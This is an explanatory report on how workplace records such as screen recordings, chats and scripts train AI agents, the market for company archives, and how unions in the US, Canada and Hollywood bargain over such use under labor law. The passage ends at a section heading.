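# Collective bargaining over workplace data used to train AI

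## What workplace data is and how it trains AI

Collective bargaining over workplace data is negotiation between workers and employers about whether records of people doing their jobs may be used to train artificial intelligence, and on what terms. These records, which this report calls workplace interaction data, include messages, documents, performances, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. Most are produced during ordinary work. They have become valuable because developers now build AI agents, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own, and an agent can learn a job from records of someone doing it.

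Workplace data causes conflict because a worker's ordinary activity can train a system that does the same job, and the employer usually controls the records. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when Meta began recording US employees' clicks and keystrokes in 2026, one employee asked about opting out, and the chief technology officer replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop". Employers can reasonably say that they paid for the hours, own the machines and keep many of these records anyway, for accounting or security. Developers add that agents need real examples of office work. Workers answer that their wages pay for the work itself, such as a script or a refund, and were set without accounting for its use in training a replacement.

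### Four kinds of data

A worker's say over a record depends partly on who owns it, and in the United States ownership varies with the kind of record.

Finished works are the scripts, articles, drawings and computer programs that a worker delivers. US copyright law treats the employer as the author of whatever an employee writes as part of the job (lawyers call this a "work made for hire"). A freelancer normally keeps the copyright unless a contract says otherwise, though in film the contract usually makes the studio the author. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google offered some developers of popular Android apps money for their code, on terms that let them keep their intellectual property. A developer who owns her app can refuse such an offer, but an engineer who wrote the same code on a salary has no copyright to withhold and must rely on whatever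 protection her contract gives.

The producer normally owns the recording of a film or voice session, but many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their face and voice. A producer therefore generally needs permission for a digital replica, meaning an AI-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. The right gives much weaker protection against a model that learns from thousands of performances and imitates none of them recognisably.

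Communications and files are workplace emails, chat messages, support tickets, calendars, meeting transcripts and shared documents. The employer runs the accounts, can export their contents, and usually owns the copyright in messages that employees write for work. But these archives also contain private details about staff, customers and outsiders who did not consent, and privacy law may give some of them a claim. In *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, a Swedish report on the trade in such archives, Stenlund (2026) notes that it is unclear who has the right to sell them and that employees may never hear of the sale.

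A workflow trace is a time-ordered record of the steps a worker took to complete a task on a computer. Copyright barely applies to it, since a series of clicks is hardly a work of authorship. Whoever operates the recording software controls the trace, and on a work computer that is the employer or a vendor it has hired. Unlike scripts and emails, which would exist without any AI project, a detailed trace usually exists only because someone installed a recorder, so a union can bargain over a specific event, the installation.

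### From a refund to a training example

A clerk at an online shop who handles a complaint about a broken mug might open the order, click "Refund", type the amount and confirm. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a recording of such a task becomes training material. Its recorder runs in the background on a person's own computer and captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the buttons and fields on display.

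A typical task can produce thousands of low-level signals, which makes the raw recording far too dense to train on, so software first compresses it. The software reduces the mouse's path to its start and end points, merges successive key presses into one typed string, and combines small scrolls into a single scroll. It then pairs each action with the screen just before it. For a click, it uses a frame from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on "Refund" would reveal where to click. After the last action, it adds a final screen and a marker that the task is over.

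The refund now looks like this:

| Screen state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Order page: one mug, $24, delivered | Click "Refund" | Refund form, amount blank |
| Refund form, amount blank | Type "24.00" | Refund form, amount filled in |
| Refund form, amount filled in | Click "Confirm" | Order page marked "refunded" |

The outcome is a $24 payment to the customer's card, which the shop's ledger records.

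The most direct use of such a trace is imitation learning. The developer gives a model the instruction *I* ("refund this order, item damaged"), the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen *s*ᵢ, and the model estimates the probability of each possible next action, *P*(*a*ᵢ | *I*, *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ᵢ). Training raises the probability the model assigns to the action the clerk actually took. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 22,625 tasks for this purpose, averaging 18.6 steps each.

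A model that the researchers trained directly on about 27,000 traces completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. They then had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out reasoning for every step, describing what the screen showed, what had happened so far and why the action came next. With that addition and several others, their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test. Model size and training recipe also changed, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the reasoning, but separate experiments showed that it mattered a good deal. In a pay negotiation, a developer could use this result to argue that raw traces are worth little until someone has processed them, while a union could respond that the traces wouldn't exist without the workers.

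The clerk doesn't have to be perfect, either. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept recordings that contained mistakes. A checking program flagged each wrong step and left it out of the actions the model was trained to copy, while the program's comments helped the model learn to notice an error and recover.

Developers also use traces and files to build practice environments, which the industry calls reinforcement-learning gyms. For example, a developer builds a mock refund system, stocks it with invented customers and complaints, and has the agent attempt refunds repeatedly. Successful attempts earn a reward, and training makes the behaviour behind them more likely. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project to produce such environments in quantity, the agent receives a screenshot and responds with a click or typing, much as the clerk would. Real records make these environments more realistic because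 they show how customers actually complain, which exceptions come up and who has to approve what. The Chinese newswire 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), gives the example of a single computer fault that leaves a ticket from a locked-out employee, a chat in which engineers discuss the cause, an email with the solution and a change to the code. A developer could give an agent the ticket and check whether it arrives at the fix.

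That last step, grading, requires only the outcome. In *UI-Mate* (2026), a study of agents that work from demonstrations, a program checks the final state of the machine, not the steps taken to reach it. In the mug example, it would check that the right customer received $24 exactly once. The shop's past refunds can supply the correct answers.

*UI-Mate* also shows that an agent can use the clerk's record without being trained on it. The agent can consult a demonstration while it works, following the live screen where the two disagree. A contract that forbids the employer to "train" AI on staff recordings might not cover this use, and a lawyer could also dispute whether it covers mock environments and answer keys.

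Keystroke bans have a similar gap. *Watch and Learn* (2025) starts with a model that infers, from two consecutive screens, the action that led from one to the other. For example, if a refund form follows an order page, the model can infer that the worker clicked "Refund". An employer that stopped logging keystrokes but kept screen recordings could therefore recover much of the lost data.

The same technique affects workers' leverage because it can turn public videos into training data. *Watch and Learn* applies it to tutorial videos from the web. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), which describes a shortage of data as the bottleneck for computer-use agents, also applies it to public recordings. Such videos are plentiful for common tasks like using a spreadsheet, but they seem a poor substitute for workplace data on tasks that few people have filmed, such as how a particular company settles a disputed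 refund.

### The market for company files

In 2024 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, complained that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere", according to Platformer. By 2026 buyers had decided that company archives came close to being such a pool. *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, from the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), excerpts a WIRED report that called the result a "gold rush".

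Many of the sellers are start-ups that have failed. When the captioning company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold thirteen years of Slack messages, emails and task tickets, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, a firm that handles the paperwork of closing companies, brokered the sale. Its page *For data asset buyers* offers "Source Code" and "Workspace Data", separately or together, with samples to inspect before purchase. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America, reports that SimpleClosure has made more than 150 deals since April and that 47% of its business now includes a sale of code or data. The firm expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year.

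Prices vary widely. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, again drawing on Forbes, gives $10,000 to $100,000 as the usual range for one company's archive. Keelan Miskell, who shut down a crypto start-up, got about $25,000 for the code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for the workspace files. The data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a start-up that had announced its sale to a larger firm eight days earlier. Cailian Press reports that Warmly's founder refused the offer and several similar approaches afterwards. Google paid $10 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines.

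Money on this scale has attracted specialist firms. Protege, which helps companies judge whether their data is fit to sell, handled at least $100 million of deals in the first part of 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Surge AI buys archives to build practice environments. In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes such environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Nick Heiner, who runs Surge's environment work, told MIT Technology Review that one firm's Slack archive can be more valuable than another firm's chats, emails and calendars combined if its conversations are varied and probing.

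It is hard to say whether buyers are right to pay these prices. According to the same MIT Technology Review report, no company has published a test comparing training on real company data with training on the alternatives. The prices are therefore evidence of what buyers hope the data will do, not of how well it works.

Sellers respond to privacy complaints by de-identifying the data, which means removing or replacing details that point to particular people. WIRED found that virtually all the data companies claim that no personal information goes into AI models. In the same article, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, EPIC's general counsel, doubted that anonymising "can fully get rid of privacy issues". The doubt seems reasonable, especially for chat logs, where a nickname, a job and a complaint about the boss may identify someone as well as a surname would. Even perfect de-identification would not settle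 the labour question, because an AI agent can learn the refund procedure just as well from records that don't name the clerk.

### How much of the work agents can do

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the most direct measure of how far AI agents can replace people in paid computer work. It uses 240 real freelance projects from the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a human 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

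That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year, but it doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of jobs. Freelance projects have a brief and an end, whereas most employees handle a stream of half-specified requests that depend on knowing the firm. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Buyers of Slack archives hope to acquire the knowledge of the firm that such work requires.

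### What workers can bargain for

A union is an organisation through which workers deal with an employer as a group. In the United States, it represents everyone in a defined bargaining unit, such as all the refund clerks at a company, including those who never joined the union. If talks succeed, the union and the employer sign a collective agreement, a binding contract that sets terms for everyone in the unit. Federal law determines which topics the employer has to negotiate over.

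A union's main source of pressure is the threat of a strike, a collective refusal to work. Most US agreements rule out strikes during their term, so the pressure is greatest when an agreement expires. An employer that starts recording screens in the first year of a three-year agreement may face no strike over it until the agreement expires.

Between negotiations, unions enforce the contract through grievance arbitration. The union files a grievance, which is a complaint that the employer has broken a particular clause. If meetings with management don't settle it, a private arbitrator accepted by both sides hears the evidence, decides whether the employer broke the clause and, if so, orders a remedy. Courts seldom overturn the decision. But the arbitrator applies the contract as written, so the union may have little to argue from if the contract doesn't mention AI or data.

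The main strategic choice is what to put in the clause. Suppose the refund clerks learn that their employer wants to record their screens and sell the recordings.

They could ask for notice, which would require the employer to tell the union before recording or selling anything but would still let the employer go ahead. This is the easiest demand for an employer to grant, and it has some value, since a union can't oppose a sale it hasn't heard of. But if notice arrives after the buyer has trained a model on the recordings, there is little left to negotiate, because nobody can easily remove what the model learned from one company's refunds.

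Consent goes further and requires someone's permission, so the contract has to specify whose. If each clerk decides for herself, the employer can put the form among the hiring papers, and a clerk who needs the job will sign. The people who made recordings for Wang and colleagues also signed consent forms, but they had signed up to make recordings. A union is harder to pressure than a frightened clerk on her own, but its refusal also binds clerks who would happily have sold their data.

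Limits on use restrict the employer regardless of who consents. A clause might let the employer use the recordings to catch fraud and coach new staff, but forbid selling them or using them to build a refund agent, and require their deletion after ninety days. Such limits protect jobs most directly, so employers have the most reason to resist them. They also depend heavily on definitions. As the refund example shows, a ban on "training" leaves room for argument about whether it covers grading and live guidance.

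Workers can allow their data to be used in exchange for payment, which can be a fee for each recording, a share of the sale or a contribution to a common fund. The sums may be disappointing. An archive usually sells for $10,000 to $100,000, so at a company with fifty employees each worker would get between $200 and $2,000, even if the workers received all of the money. That might be a fair price for old messages, but it is poor compensation for losing a job. Clerks who expect the AI agent to replace them would do better to bargain over its deployment or over severance than over payment for their data.

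## When US employers must bargain over training on workers' data

The National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 law that governs most private-sector bargaining, requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". It is unsettled whether that phrase covers training AI on workers' records. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, does not appear to have decided a case on the question, so lawyers on both sides have to argue from older disputes over hidden cameras and the dismissal of cleaners.

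Topics covered by the phrase "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment" in the National Labor Relations Act are mandatory subjects of bargaining. An employer must give the union notice and bargain before changing any of them. Since *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), a unilateral change has counted as a refusal to bargain even when the employer acted in good faith. The employer may decline to bargain over other topics.

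The duty to bargain requires an employer to negotiate in good faith, but not to reach an agreement. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer may usually go ahead with its last offer, unless the existing contract forbids it. A US union that establishes this duty therefore gets notice, information and time, but not the veto that a German works council has over some monitoring software.

### Is worker data a mandatory subject?

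The usual test comes from *Ford Motor Co. v. NLRB* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that Ford had to bargain over prices in its factory cafeteria. An employer must bargain over a topic if it is "plainly germane" to the working environment and is not among the managerial decisions at "the core of entrepreneurial control".

Unions begin their argument with cases about workplace surveillance. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the Board held that a company had to bargain over hidden cameras, one of which it had put in a restroom. The Board compared the cameras with drug tests and polygraphs, which it already treated as mandatory subjects of bargaining, because all three intrude on workers and can get them fired. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took the same view in *Brewers and Maltsters* (2005). In that case, Anheuser-Busch had hidden cameras where brewery workers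 took breaks and disciplined sixteen people over what the cameras showed.

A screen recorder tracks a refund clerk more closely than any camera in a brewery would, and if she can't turn it off, running it is part of her job. A supervisor could later use the recordings to discipline her, whatever their original purpose. The union therefore seems to have a strong case that the employer must bargain over installing a recorder.

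An employer would answer that those cases depended on discipline and privacy. If it removes names and keeps the recordings away from supervisors, it can argue that the clerk's working day has not changed. It would add that building a refund agent is a business decision like the one in *First National Maintenance* (1981). In that case, a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to end the contract. When a decision concerns the profitability of the business but eliminates jobs, the Court required bargaining only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in *Fibreboard* (1964) supports employers even more directly, because it named investment in labor-saving machinery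 as a decision that an employer may make alone.

Unions can also cite *Fibreboard*. The company replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers, and the Court required it to bargain because the same work continued in the same plant under similar conditions. An AI agent that processes the same refunds is arguably as much like that contractor as like a machine.

The union has a weaker argument when the employer reuses records it already has. If the employer trains a model on old chat logs, nobody's daily work changes, so the union has to argue that the new use threatens jobs or takes something that wages didn't pay for. A sale of the records to an outside developer is even harder to challenge because it looks like the sale of any other asset. In that case, the union may do better to demand a fee for workers whenever the employer sells their records. Wages are expressly a mandatory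 subject of bargaining, and such a fee arguably counts as wages.

### A recorder in the middle of a contract

Suppose that in the second year of a three-year agreement, the clerks' employer installs a screen recorder to train an AI refund agent. The agreement doesn't mention AI. Like many US contracts, it has a management-rights clause, which reserves certain decisions to the employer. This one gives the employer the right "to introduce new equipment and methods".

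The union must first show a change that the Board would consider "material, substantial and significant". This is easy if the clerks' computers had no recorder before. But if the employer already recorded screens to catch fraud, it can argue that only the use of the files has changed. In *Rust Craft Broadcasting* (1976), the Board let an employer replace handwritten time records with a time clock without bargaining, since the clock only enforced an existing rule more reliably. The union would reply that training a replacement is a different use from catching fraud, and that the difference matters to the clerks being recorded. I expect that dispute to be close.

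An employer can also defend a change as established practice, though the Board narrowed that defense in *Wendt* and *Tecnocap* (both 2023). Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel, decides which charges to prosecute and wants to widen the defense again. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey 2026), she complains that the two rulings require bargaining over "every single issue", even where the employer has long acted in the same way. If she succeeds, employers will more easily defend a change by pointing to years of routine monitoring.

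Assuming that the recorder is a change and a mandatory subject, the employer's best argument is that the union has already signed away its right to bargain. The Board has changed its test for waiver twice in recent years. In *MV Transportation* (2019), it adopted the "contract coverage" test, under which an employer may act without bargaining if its decision falls within the scope of a contract clause, even if the clause doesn't mention the decision specifically. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), a case about a waste hauler that put cameras in its trucks, the Board went back to requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. The employer must now show that the union knowingly gave up bargaining over the particular matter.

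The choice between the two standards could by itself decide the clerks' case. A screen recorder is plausibly "new equipment", so the employer would have a good chance of winning under *MV Transportation*. It would probably lose under *Endurance*, because a union that accepted new equipment did not clearly agree to let its members train a replacement.

Both tests have merit. No contract can list every future event, and an employer that gave up something in exchange for a broad clause can reasonably expect to rely on it. But a clause written with printers and scanners in mind is weak evidence that anyone bargained over AI. Jacobin's *It's Not Looking Good at the National Labor Relations Board* (2025) welcomed *Endurance* for freeing unions from the worst features of management-rights clauses. The law firm Benesch notes that Carey wants to restore *MV Transportation*.

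*Endurance* may protect the clerks less than it seems to, even while it stands. Labor Relations Update's *On the Chopping Block* (2026) points out that some federal appeals courts have long used the contract coverage test. The D.C. Circuit is one of them, and any employer that loses before the Board can appeal there. A careful union would therefore write into the contract that the management-rights clause does not extend to collecting, using or selling worker data for AI. That wording should work under either test. Employers, by contrast, want flexibility and language that confirms management's right to use technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

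### Bargaining over effects only

An employer that is allowed to make a decision alone usually still has to bargain over its effects on workers. The Supreme Court said so in *First National Maintenance*, and added that the talks must come at a meaningful time. Adam Forman, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green, told Bloomberg Government that even employers with strong management-rights language in their union contracts must give notice and discuss the effects of new technology.

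For the clerks, effects bargaining would cover retraining, severance, the order of layoffs and whether supervisors may use the recordings in discipline. As with late notice, timing is a problem, because the recorder may run for a year before anyone loses a job. The union should ask for effects bargaining when the employer introduces the recorder, though the employer may reply that there are no effects yet.

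A dispute over whether an employer should have bargained can start as late as the layoffs themselves. Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reports a charge by the Communications Workers of America that Microsoft included more than 400 unionized game workers in mass layoffs without negotiating. The charge concerns layoffs, not AI training, but refund clerks who waited until the AI agent arrived to seek bargaining would be in much the same position.

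### What the union can find out

The duty to bargain includes supplying information that the union needs to represent its members. Under *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), the information only has to be probably relevant and useful. The clerks' union could ask what the recorder captures, how long the employer keeps the files, who receives them and whether they will be used to train a model. It could also ask for the contract with the software vendor, but it would have to explain why it needs the contract, because that document is not directly about the clerks' pay and conditions.

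Confidentiality can limit what an employer must give the union. In *Detroit Edison* (1979), a union challenging promotions asked for the company's aptitude tests and the scores of named employees. The company offered to show the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union and to release scores with each employee's consent. The Supreme Court held that it did not have to disclose more. The clerks' employer could likewise protect a vendor's trade secrets or the contents of individual recordings, but the Board expects an employer with a real confidentiality interest to propose an alternative, such as a summary or a nondisclosure agreement. An employer would also struggle to justify withholding recordings from the union on privacy grounds if it sent the same recordings to a developer.

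### What the Board can order

If the union wins, the Board can order the employer to bargain, remove the recorder and post a notice admitting the violation, but it cannot impose a fine. Steffens told a House committee that the penalties under the Act were "laughably slight".

An order to restore the earlier state of affairs could plausibly require the employer to delete the recordings. There is no clear precedent for making the employer delete a model trained on them, and a developer that bought the files would not normally be a party to the case.

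Compensation is just as uncertain, since the Board orders back pay for losses and a clerk who was recorded lost no wages. When *Brewers and Maltsters* returned to the Board, it refused in 2007 to reverse the discipline of the brewery workers, who had lost wages, even though the company had found their misconduct with cameras it had installed unlawfully. The Board showed similar restraint in February 2026, when it ruled that GE Appliances had broken the law by giving some workers a raise without bargaining but, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), refused to extend the raise to the whole unit.

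*Thryv* (2022) gave unions a broader remedy, compensation for any direct or foreseeable financial harm. Appeals courts have disagreed about it, and Carey intends to ask the Board to reconsider. Even under *Thryv*, the clerks would have to quantify their loss. The price of the recordings might serve as evidence, but no one seems to have tested that argument.

The union must also file a charge within six months of when it knew or should have known of the violation, which is a short time if the employer never announced the recording. If the contract covers AI, the union can use grievance arbitration instead, as Politico's journalists did.

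### The Board in late 2026

Jennifer Abruzzo, who served as NLRB general counsel before Carey, treated workplace surveillance as a priority. She signed an agreement on the subject with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Board announced in *National Labor Relations Board and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Announce New Partnership*. She also urged the Board to presume that some intrusive monitoring was unlawful, in guidance that her acting successor withdrew in February 2025.

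The Board then lacked a quorum for much of 2025. President Trump had fired a member, Gwynne Wilcox, which left it with fewer than the three members it needs to decide cases, as Georgetown Law's *The Uncertain Future of the NLRB* explains. The Senate confirmed new members that December and a third Republican in August 2026, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. By custom, the Board overturns a precedent only with at least three votes, which the Republicans now have. In September, they overturned their first precedent, on how far employers may discipline workers for outbursts during protests.

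*Endurance* still appears to be in force. Carey has told the regional offices to keep applying existing law, and the law firm Jackson Lewis advises employers that current precedent controls until the Board changes it. But an employer planning to install a recorder in 2027 could reasonably bet that the test will be more favorable to employers by the time its case is decided.

Sources disagree more about the Board's capacity. Carey reports that staff have finished investigating 9,247 of the cases that were pending in January 2026, cutting that backlog by more than half. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that the Board dismissed 34.7% of the charges that unions filed against employers between January 2025 and April 2026, 14.2 percentage points more than in 2024. Its figures leave out withdrawn charges, and a higher dismissal rate doesn't prove that the Board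 threw out good cases. Still, *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle 2026) describes an understaffed agency that has made it harder to submit complaints. The Board's handling of charges matters here because courts can't review a general counsel's refusal to prosecute, so the clerks' case at the Board is over if Carey declines their charge.

The closest known charge concerns the use of AI, not its training. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, accused Llama Productions of using an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in the video game Fortnite without bargaining over the replacement of performers' work. A union with a strong test case on AI training may also have good reason not to bring it now. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* describes a union of student workers that withdrew its petition partly to keep the current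 Board from overturning a favorable precedent.

### Airline workers

Airlines and railroads fall under the Railway Labor Act, so the Board has no jurisdiction over them. Their collective agreements do not expire but become open to amendment on a set date, and they stay in force while the parties negotiate. Workers may not strike over new terms until a federal mediation agency releases the parties from mediation and a 30-day cooling-off period ends. Until then, the employer must also keep existing working conditions unchanged, and a court can order it to do so.

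The Railway Labor Act, which covers railroads and airlines, bars an employer from introducing a new recording tool during bargaining only if the dispute is major, meaning that it is about creating or changing contract terms. A disagreement over what the current contract already allows is a minor dispute, which goes to arbitration, and the employer may usually act in the meantime. In *Conrail* (1989), a railroad added drug testing to its routine medical exams and argued that past practice permitted it. The Supreme Court held that a dispute is minor if the employer has an arguable basis for its action in the agreement, including established practices. An airline that already monitored its clerks' screens could try the same argument for recording those screens to train AI.

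### Workers without a union

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that unions represented 11.1% of wage and salary workers in 2024, including those covered by a contract who had not joined. In the private sector, membership is about 6%.

The National Labor Relations Act protects many nonunion workers when they protest together. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), seven machinists without a union walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and their employer fired them. The Supreme Court upheld the Board's order to reinstate them. Refund clerks who signed a joint petition against screen recording would have similar protection. The Act does not cover supervisors, independent contractors or government employees.

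The employer can't fire the clerks for the petition, but it doesn't have to respond. A clerk who keeps working while refusing to run the recorder may lose her protection, because the Board generally does not let workers choose which parts of the job to do. To be protected, a worker who complains alone must show that the complaint is linked to a group concern. *Miller Plastic Products* (2023) made that link easier to prove, but Carey wants the Board to revisit the decision.

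### Refusals to bargain in Canada

Canadian labor boards have largely avoided the US division between mandatory and other bargaining subjects. Even so, Phan Nay (2026) reports in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* that employers in British Columbia have turned down AI proposals from longshore workers, health workers and teachers. At the British Columbia Institute of Technology, the staff union asked to add AI to the contract's terms on technological change, create a joint committee, and require the institute to disclose AI surveillance and have people review AI decisions on hiring and discipline. Chris Hudson, a vice-president at the institute, said the pace of change made it "impractical" to agree on wording. The union had other priorities and dropped the proposals.

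Film workers in the same province have a contract that defines machine learning and generative AI and requires the employer to consult the union before deploying an AI tool. Hudson has a point that a clause naming current tools may miss later ones. Some of the contract's language dates from 2023, and Crystal Braunwarth, who represents the workers' union, told Phan Nay that it "holds up, but it definitely needs a revamp". Contracts come up for renewal every few years, so both sides can revise the wording then.

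Ontario's hospital workers lost a similar argument before an arbitration board, which sets contract terms when the two sides can't agree. Their union wanted hospitals to give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The board refused in an August 2026 award covering 14,000 employees because the contract's existing article on technological change was already broad enough, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The union can now quote the board's reading if a hospital claims that the article doesn't cover AI.

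Some Canadian employers have made small concessions. Wexler (2026) reports in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* that the University of Toronto signed a letter of intent recognizing a need to protect employee data after its staff came close to striking in the fall of 2026. The letter offers no outright protection from AI agents.

### Proposals to widen bargaining

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to US unions, argues in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to act on that knowledge. It backs the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, a bill to make organizing easier and strengthen enforcement. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, the bill would ban compulsory anti-union meetings and introduce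 civil penalties for employers and corporate officers. Penalties would help the refund clerks, whose employer currently risks little more than an order to bargain, but would not settle whether training data is a mandatory subject of bargaining. An earlier institute report, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, addressed that question more directly by suggesting that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

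The Roosevelt Institute, another progressive think tank, is more concerned with the limits of bargaining one company at a time. If the clerks win a ban on selling their recordings, a developer can buy recordings from a nonunion competitor. Sectoral bargaining would prevent this by setting common terms for a whole industry or region, but federal labor law bars states from creating such a system for most private employers. In the institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* (November 2026), Patrick Oakford proposes that Congress lift this restriction for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technologies. He also discusses industry standard boards, which are public bodies that set minimum conditions across an industry.

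Employers have long fought the PRO Act. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that the act would reclassify many independent contractors as employees and override state laws that let workers decline to pay union fees. The argument against sectoral rules is that they would bind companies that never agreed to them and apply the same terms to a small shop and a large retailer. Employers also want flexibility over AI, and an industry-wide agreement would be slower to revise than a single company's contract.

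Some of labor's supporters also have doubts. The Nation's *How Workers Can Achieve Real Power* raises the questions of what would happen to a government-run system under a hostile administration and whether national minimums would become maximums. It argues instead for building industry standards by expanding unions at individual workplaces.

Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms has improved the PRO Act's chances in Congress, and In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urges Democrats to pass a stronger version. President Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

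## The Writers Guild: notice when scripts are licensed for training

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, has won a limited form of the notice that the refund clerks might ask for. Since May 2026, a studio that licenses scripts for AI training must in some cases notify the Guild and, if asked, meet to discuss the deal. The studio doesn't need the Guild's consent, and it may pay the writers nothing. The Guild bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services.

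### AI-written scripts and the 2023 agreement

AI was one of the issues in the Guild's 148-day strike in 2023. A studio could have asked a chatbot to draft a screenplay and then hired a person to fix it for a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for a new script. In the first days of the strike, the Guild complained that the AMPTP was refusing to discuss significant AI protections, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*.

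The studios eventually accepted terms that remove most of the incentive to do this. Under Article 72 of the 2023 agreement (WGA, 2023), neither generative AI (GAI in the contract) nor older kinds of AI can be a "writer". Text from such a system therefore isn't "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, outlines and other writing it covers.

One of the contract's examples shows the effect on pay. A company gives Writer A an unpublished screenplay produced by generative AI and tells her to rewrite it. The company must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra amount due to a writer who starts without assigned material. The AI draft doesn't reduce her screen credit either. If the company later hires Writer B to rewrite her version, it owes B only the rewrite minimum, and A's script counts when the credits are decided.

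The company must also tell a writer when material it gives her came from generative AI. It can't require her to write with a program such as ChatGPT, and she needs its consent to use one herself. If she uses one, the result still counts as literary material.

The studios seem to have followed these terms. Written By, the Guild's magazine, reported in 2025 that the Guild had met separately with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate scripts. The Guild presumably relied on what the studios disclosed and what its members reported, so it could have missed some cases.

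The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on scripts. Studio executives reportedly did not want to give up the right to train their own tools on scripts because they believed technology companies were already doing so. In paragraph F of Article 72, both sides acknowledged that the law was uncertain and reserved their rights, so the Guild may argue that training on its members' work is unlawful, and a studio may argue that it is lawful. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the deal would be a model for other creative industries. It may be a good model for dealing with AI-written text, but it does not include a rule on training that other industries could copy.

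### Why studio ownership weakens the writers' position

The studio normally owns the copyright in a script it commissions, so the writer can't use copyright to stop the studio from training a model on it. She usually can't sue an outside developer for copying the script either, because that claim belongs to the studio. John August, who co-chaired the Guild's 2026 negotiating committee, conceded before the talks that "the companies own the copyrights on this material", according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. Performers are better placed, since studios generally need their consent to make digital copies of them.

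The agreement also gives the writers of certain original works "separated rights", which let them keep some uses of the material, such as publishing it as a book. The Guild relied on these rights in a December 2024 letter to the heads of seven companies, which Screen Daily printed in full. It argued that studios hold the writers' reserved rights "in trust" under Article 50 of the agreement. By this argument, if those rights include AI training, the studios have a duty to protect them.

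The letter urged the studios to take immediate legal action against any company that had trained AI on members' work. The Atlantic had just reported on a training dataset containing dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The Guild's leaders wrote that the studios "have done nothing to stop this theft" (Los Angeles Times, *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI*, 2024).

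The trust argument is ingenious but narrow, because it helps only writers with separated rights. It would often exclude a staff writer who joins an established series. It also depends on counting AI training among the uses that writers kept, although the people who drafted those articles are very unlikely to have considered it. Paragraph F leaves the Guild free to make the argument, but the claim it describes requires both that training fall within the reserved rights and that the law not otherwise permit it. The claim fails the second requirement if courts decide that training is fair use, which is use of copyrighted work that needs no permission.

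Studios also have reasons not to sue. They may want to do business with the developers, and losing a case would help establish that training is fair use. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, but that case is about pictures of their characters, whereas the Guild had asked them to defend scripts.

### The conditions for notice

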